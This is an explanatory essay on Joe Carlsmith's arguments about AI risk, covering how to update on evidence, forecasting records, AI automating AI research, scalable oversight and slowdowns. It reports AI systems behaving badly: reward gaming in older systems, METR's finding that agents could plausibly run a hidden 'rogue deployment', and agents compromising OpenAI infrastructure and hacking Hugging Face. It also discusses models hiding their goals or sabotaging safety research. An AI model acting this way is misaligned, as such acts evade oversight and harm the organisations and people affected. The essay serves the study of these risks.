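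Thorstad doesn't think the known examples of misaligned AI come close. In one, a system trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He expects a model trained on most of human knowledge to understand its instructions better than that. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

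However, a model's answer is weak evidence of what it will do. Thorstad acknowledges this elsewhere in the paper, noting that a system aiming to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them its plans. But the chance that a system is hiding its goals doesn't show that those goals are catastrophic, so his demand for a stronger argument is fair.

### Saying in advance what would change your mind

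Carlsmith advises sceptics of every kind to name their crux, the piece of evidence that would change their view. They should then estimate the chance that they will ever see it, not just check whether they see it today, and say what they would believe if they did. For example, someone who is calm because GPT-4 can't do a certain task should ask how they would feel about a later model that can.

*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a post from October 2023, tries to follow this advice. For each topic, the author wrote down an expectation, what would violate it, and how much that should change their mind. For example, the author was 70% confident that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would both adopt policies linking safety measures to dangerous capabilities by the end of 2024, and would have become moderately more worried if they hadn't. Both had published such policies by May 2024. The author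 also expected between three and ten significant advances in alignment research during 2024, and planned to update substantially if there were more.

The post includes a warning that writing these commitments down could make it harder to respond well if an event happened in an unforeseen way. Chess is the standard example. Suppose someone in 1970 had said that a computer beating the world champion would make them 30% confident of doom, if it won by general reasoning, but only 1% if it won by brute-force search. If they thought general reasoning was 90% likely to be the method, their credence given a computer victory should have been

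0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 1% = 27.1%.

When the computer won, they would also have learned that it relied heavily on search, so they could reasonably have lowered their estimate to 1%. Carlsmith thinks this kind of revision is legitimate, but it is also an easy excuse for moving the goalposts. It is more convincing when the person can explain what they had wrongly expected to accompany the milestone.

Docker raised the harder problem that there may be no warning to use as a crux. If AI is harmless until it crosses a threshold and then kills everyone, nobody can test the theory in time. Carlsmith agrees that this is possible and calls it a bad situation. He also doesn't expect a series of accidents with steadily rising death tolls. An AI system able to kill a million people but not everyone would have to fall within a narrow range of ability, and would probably have to misjudge its chances.

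But he thinks it more likely that a catastrophe would follow visible signs, such as models behaving badly in tests, safety methods failing and governments regulating unwisely. The hopeful stories also involve predictions, for instance that researchers might come to understand their models or that companies might slow down. If those things keep failing to happen, people who were relying on them should worry more. Carlsmith wants people who are already worried to let evidence change their minds too. In 2018 he overheard one of them say they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That repeats the mistake of the witch trials, where nothing could count in favour of the accused.

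### What has happened since 2023

Carlsmith's example of a startling future event was a GPT-7 that could solve Millennium Prize problems. In 2026 AI solved two of them. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as *Live Science* reported in "Why would you ruin your career?". In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Claude, the company's AI, had helped to find it. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

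The sceptic from the earlier example gave this a 1 in 1,000 chance and said it would raise their credence in doom to 1%. Their credence should now be 1%, unless they have also learned something that lowers it. They might say that mathematics has turned out to be like chess, because a computer can check every step of a proof and nothing similar exists for strategy or persuasion. That is reasonable, but a chess engine can only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software.

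In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, sooner than he had thought earlier that year. He gave AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason. He had changed his mind about when powerful AI will arrive, but neither the mathematical proofs nor his new forecast is much evidence about whether it will be misaligned.

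Forecasters had underestimated progress for years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with outstanding records of prediction, about a range of threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the early answers with what happened. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI milestones, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

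The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, and their views on existential risk, so the results don't show that the more worried experts are more reliable about doom. Forecasts of AI progress have also improved. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

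*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025, in the journal *Risk Analysis*) describes a study in which long discussion did little to bring people who were worried about AI and sceptics closer together. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved far towards the other. Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed podcast debates about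 AI, traces the dispute mainly to different forecasts and ideas about cause and effect rather than different moral values.

The 1/x bound limits how confident the sceptics can be of changing their minds much more than it limits the worriers. A sceptic at 0.12% should see at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching the worriers' 20%. A worrier at 20% can consistently be up to 80% confident of ending up as calm as the sceptics, because their credence in avoiding catastrophe would only have to rise from 80% to 99.88%. Sceptics who expect to become seriously worried therefore need to explain that expectation, whereas worriers who expect good news don't.

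Some of the evidence about misalignment points towards less worry. Older, simpler systems often exploited badly specified goals. One, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini stress in a 2023 paper that language models understand morality well. Thorstad cites them and argues that this understanding makes the models much less prone to such mistakes.

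People working on the problem disagree about how well the work is going. In memos for the February 2026 summit, some attendees wrote that alignment could be solvable and that developers had greatly reduced the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Others thought current models were still misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable.

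## A reasonable response to rapid progress

When Docker asked how to measure AI progress, Carlsmith said the most important thing to track was probably how much AI companies use AI to automate their own research. He wanted to know whether AI laboratories and chip companies were actually using AI this way and whether it was changing their pace, rather than whether a system could do the work in principle.

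### When AI does AI research

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Carlsmith worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems do some of the work of building better AI, the better systems do more of that work, and the next improvement comes sooner. He describes a whole industry in which AI takes over more and more of the labour and companies put the gains back into research, whereas older stories had a single program rewriting its own source code. AI could also design better chips, but factories take time to make them, so he worries most about a loop that runs through software alone at first, with better methods getting more out of existing chips.

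Such a loop can speed up or slow down. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, the larger workforce finishes it in three-quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. If it takes three times as much work, the doubling takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down. Acceleration is harder in practice than in this example, because research also needs chips for experiments, and a software loop doesn't supply more of them.

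Docker doubted that AI could replace a chief executive, who has to decide which ideas deserve the money. Carlsmith replied that the danger doesn't depend on replacing every human. He cited a report by Tom Davidson, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy. As Carlsmith remembered it, a company that had just trained a system able to replace human intellectual workers could use the same computing power to run about 100 million of them.

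The number is surprising, but training a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Suppose training takes 3 × 10^30 operations spread over a year, and each AI worker needs 10^15 operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so each worker uses 3 × 10^22 operations a year, and the same machines could run 100 million workers. If each worker needed 100 times as much computation, the machines could run a million, still far more than the number of researchers at any AI company. Carlsmith also mentioned that computer memory might limit the number.

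He expected AI companies to automate their own research early, because their staff are comfortable with AI and use new models before the public can. Hospitals and schools would first face regulation and political argument.

By 2026 much of this had happened for programming. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already criticised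 Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure counts the agents' running time, not how much useful research they did. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

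At both companies, people still choose what to work on. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated Claude's suggested next step above the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall.

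Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the software loop will go far. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published in November 2026, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would improve enormously within three years through software alone, with a fixed supply of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks AI research will more likely than not be fully automated in 2027. The automation figures above don't resolve the disagreement, because they show that AI can speed up research but not how quickly further improvements will get harder to find. Erdil still agreed with Kokotajlo that a 10–20% chance is high enough for society to need a plan.

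### Planning for transformative AI

Docker asked Carlsmith what people should do if they knew that transformative AI, able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive by 2030 or 2035. Carlsmith thought that in that case society should ask whether much of its intellectual work could wait. He borrowed an analogy from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which you are digging a hole while a bulldozer is on its way, and what you can dig before it arrives matters less than what the bulldozer will do.

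His example was theoretical physics. If AI will answer the open questions soon after 2035, a physicist's work mostly brings those answers forward by a few years. AI's success in mathematics in 2026 makes this argument more concrete. But it applies best to research whose results nobody needs urgently. A treatment that saves lives in 2028 is worth having even if AI would have found it in 2036. Nobody knows when AI will be able to answer the open questions in physics, and stopping physics would be a serious mistake if that turned out to be decades away.

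Carlsmith wanted people who really expect transformative AI soon to let that belief affect more than what they post on Twitter, and to ask what it means for their savings, their children's education and the institutions they rely on. But he was wary of "emergency mode", in which people use up their money, health and friendships because only the next few years seem to matter. People can't keep that up for ten years. He also thought it healthy to have parts of life in which you don't think about AI, and he advised suspicion of anyone who tells you to act at once without checking their argument, even if they are warning about something real.

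Docker mentioned stories of people who, around 2017, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years and cashed in their pensions. At the time, many thought AGI would come from training agents in increasingly large simulated environments. Carlsmith said that a person who knew AGI was coming in five years would have had little reason to save for retirement, and that even a 50% chance might affect their planning.

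A rough calculation shows how sure they needed to be. Suppose $100 in a pension gives you $70 if you cash it in now, after tax and penalties, or $200 in today's money if you leave it until retirement. Let p be the chance that AI makes the pension useless to you. If you value a dollar equally at any age, cashing in is better when

70 > (1 − p) × 200,

which means when p is above 65%. Stopping new contributions avoids the penalty, so the comparison is between $100 now and $200 later, and p only has to be above 50%. Both thresholds should really be higher, because running out of money in old age is much worse than having a bit less to spend now.

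The chance that AI arrives also differs from p. A pension might become useless because everyone is dead or because everyone is rich, but AI could also make the investments more valuable. Someone who was 80% sure of AI within five years, and thought it would make their pension useless in half of those cases, should have put p at 40% and kept the pension. They could reasonably have saved a little less, or waited a few years to see if their forecast was on track. Cashing in was reasonable only for someone very confident about both the date and the consequences.

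The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives similar advice about careers. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no achievement in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and people to need time to adapt. Someone who agrees with him has more reason to learn new skills than to abandon their career.

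### What to research if time is short

If transformative AI was coming soon, Carlsmith wanted safety researchers to work on the kinds of systems companies were already building. His first choice was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI whose work people cannot directly evaluate.

In 2023 companies trained chatbots largely through human approval. People rated a model's answers, a second model learned to predict the ratings, and developers used its predictions to train the first model. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If an AI system produces an enormous program or a plan for a new kind of nanotechnology, a rater may not know whether to approve it. Training then rewards work that looks good to people, including work they would reject if they understood it. Carlsmith worried that such work could lead to people losing power while every measure they could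 follow still looked fine.

In April 2026 Anthropic tested AI agents on a small version of this problem, in which a weak model has to supervise a stronger one. The lowest expected score was the weak model's own, and the highest was the strong model's after training on correct answers. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these scores. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. If the two scores had been 60 and 80, the humans would have reached about 65 and the agents about 79.

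However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The test also had correct answers to measure against, which people won't have when they supervise AI they can't understand.

Carlsmith's next priority was experiments on when AI systems deceive people or seek power. He disagreed with pessimists who thought pure reasoning could settle this, and wanted researchers to vary the conditions and see how often the behaviour appeared. Docker compared this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Carlsmith accepted the comparison. A model trained to show dangerous behaviour might do real harm, and publishing the result might give people harmful ideas. He still thought researchers had to find safe ways to run these experiments.

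By 2026 researchers had plenty of alarming behaviour to study. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. So research environments need strong security even when nobody is trying to make a model dangerous.

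Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model. Carlsmith found the work exciting as science, because an artificial network is far easier to inspect and alter than a living brain. But in 2023 he thought the field was at "square one", and companies didn't need it to release more powerful models, so it could easily fall behind. The field has made progress since. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's smaller models chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led to it. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is still far from a reliable way to check whether a model is lying.

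Carlsmith hoped that AI could do much of this safety research itself. Docker objected that if you use one AI system to check another, you have to know whether the first can be trusted. Carlsmith thought people exaggerated this problem, because you could use a weaker system, or one that isn't an agent, for a narrow task without trusting it with everything. He also thought it unlikely that the models of the next few years would all be plotting together. If AI was already helping to make models more powerful while sabotaging safety research, he said, people would have largely lost already.

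By November 2025 Carlsmith was less comfortable with this plan. He described the best available approach as either getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. The second would mean relying on systems that people barely knew and whose work they increasingly couldn't judge, during intense commercial and political competition. OpenAI also hopes an automated researcher can work on safety, but says it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capability. The April experiment supports the hope that AI can do useful safety research, but only where people can still check the answers.

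### What people might owe to AI

Carlsmith worries that people will treat AI badly even if they learn to control it. He thinks it very likely that digital minds can be conscious, and gives two arguments. In the first, he imagines a computer simulation that reproduces the workings of your brain. Some process in your brain causes you to say that you are conscious, and the same process causes the simulation to say that it is. If you say it because you are conscious, the simulation is probably conscious too.

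In the second argument, doctors replace your neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, and you go on talking and behaving as before. Carlsmith finds it hard to believe that your consciousness would fade without you ever mentioning it. Some people reply that consciousness may depend on the biological material itself. He acknowledges the disagreement but doubts that the proteins are what matters.

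Both arguments concern a machine that copies a brain, so they don't show that a language model is conscious. A chatbot may say it is conscious because it learned from text by people who said the same, which isn't why people say it. Carlsmith thinks a system might pretend to be conscious to gain power, and that people might dismiss a conscious one because they can see how its parts work. He adds that people don't have to let a being kill them just because it matters morally.

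Because these questions may stay open for a long time, he looks for precautions that take few resources. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested saving AI systems, so that people who later decide they wronged the systems can try to make up for it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes later compensation possible but doesn't guarantee it. And if each separate conversation with a model is what matters morally, the weights alone won't preserve it.

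### Working inside an AI company

Carlsmith announced on 3 November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design Claude's constitution. In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, published as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, he defined an AI constitution as a description of the values and behaviour a company intends for its AI. Developers can give it to a model as instructions, but he thinks its use in producing and grading training data matters more.

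He thought the work suited his skills, and he wanted to see firsthand the pressures he had been writing about. He also acknowledged the strong objection that most of the danger comes from AI that disobeys its instructions, however well they are written. He answered that badly designed instructions can also cause disaster, as in the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Claude's constitution also doesn't necessarily cover every model that Anthropic uses internally, so it may not apply to some of the systems that METR was worried about.

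Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. One reader said his announcement that he was joining the company read like a full justification for not taking the job. Another objected to his accepting shares, because he might one day have to say that further training was unsafe and would lose money by doing so. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and his family, and to reconsider as his role changed.

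Carlsmith has continued to argue for the ability to slow AI down. In his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he questions the common view that a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by rushing whatever the other does. He imagines a 50% risk of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. If it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may not be worth the extra power.

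The case for going slowly depends on how much you fear your rival's victory. Give a surviving world led by your country a value of 1 and one led by your rival a value of v, and suppose that going slowly leads to something halfway between them. If your rival goes slowly, the expected value of rushing is 0.5 × 1 and that of going slowly is 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, so going slowly is better if v is above 1/9. Even a country that greatly prefers to win can therefore have good reason to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush anyway, and Carlsmith also worries that enforcing a slowdown could concentrate power. He wants to develop the ability to slow down now while continuing safety research.

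OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows one difficulty with partial slowdowns. When it put extra security restrictions on a model called Astra, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59% in a week, but total use hardly changed because researchers moved most of that computing power to other models. Some people inside the company wanted to go further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on safety standards.

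Joe Benton shared many of Carlsmith's fears but made the opposite choice, leaving Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. A company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, so he thinks there will be little political will to slow down until outsiders can see what is happening. Outsiders can get some access. Patel notes that by November METR had spent three months inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

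Carlsmith expects companies can do some things outsiders can't, such as studying the newest models and setting an example for the industry. But he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when doing so would badly hurt its business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.
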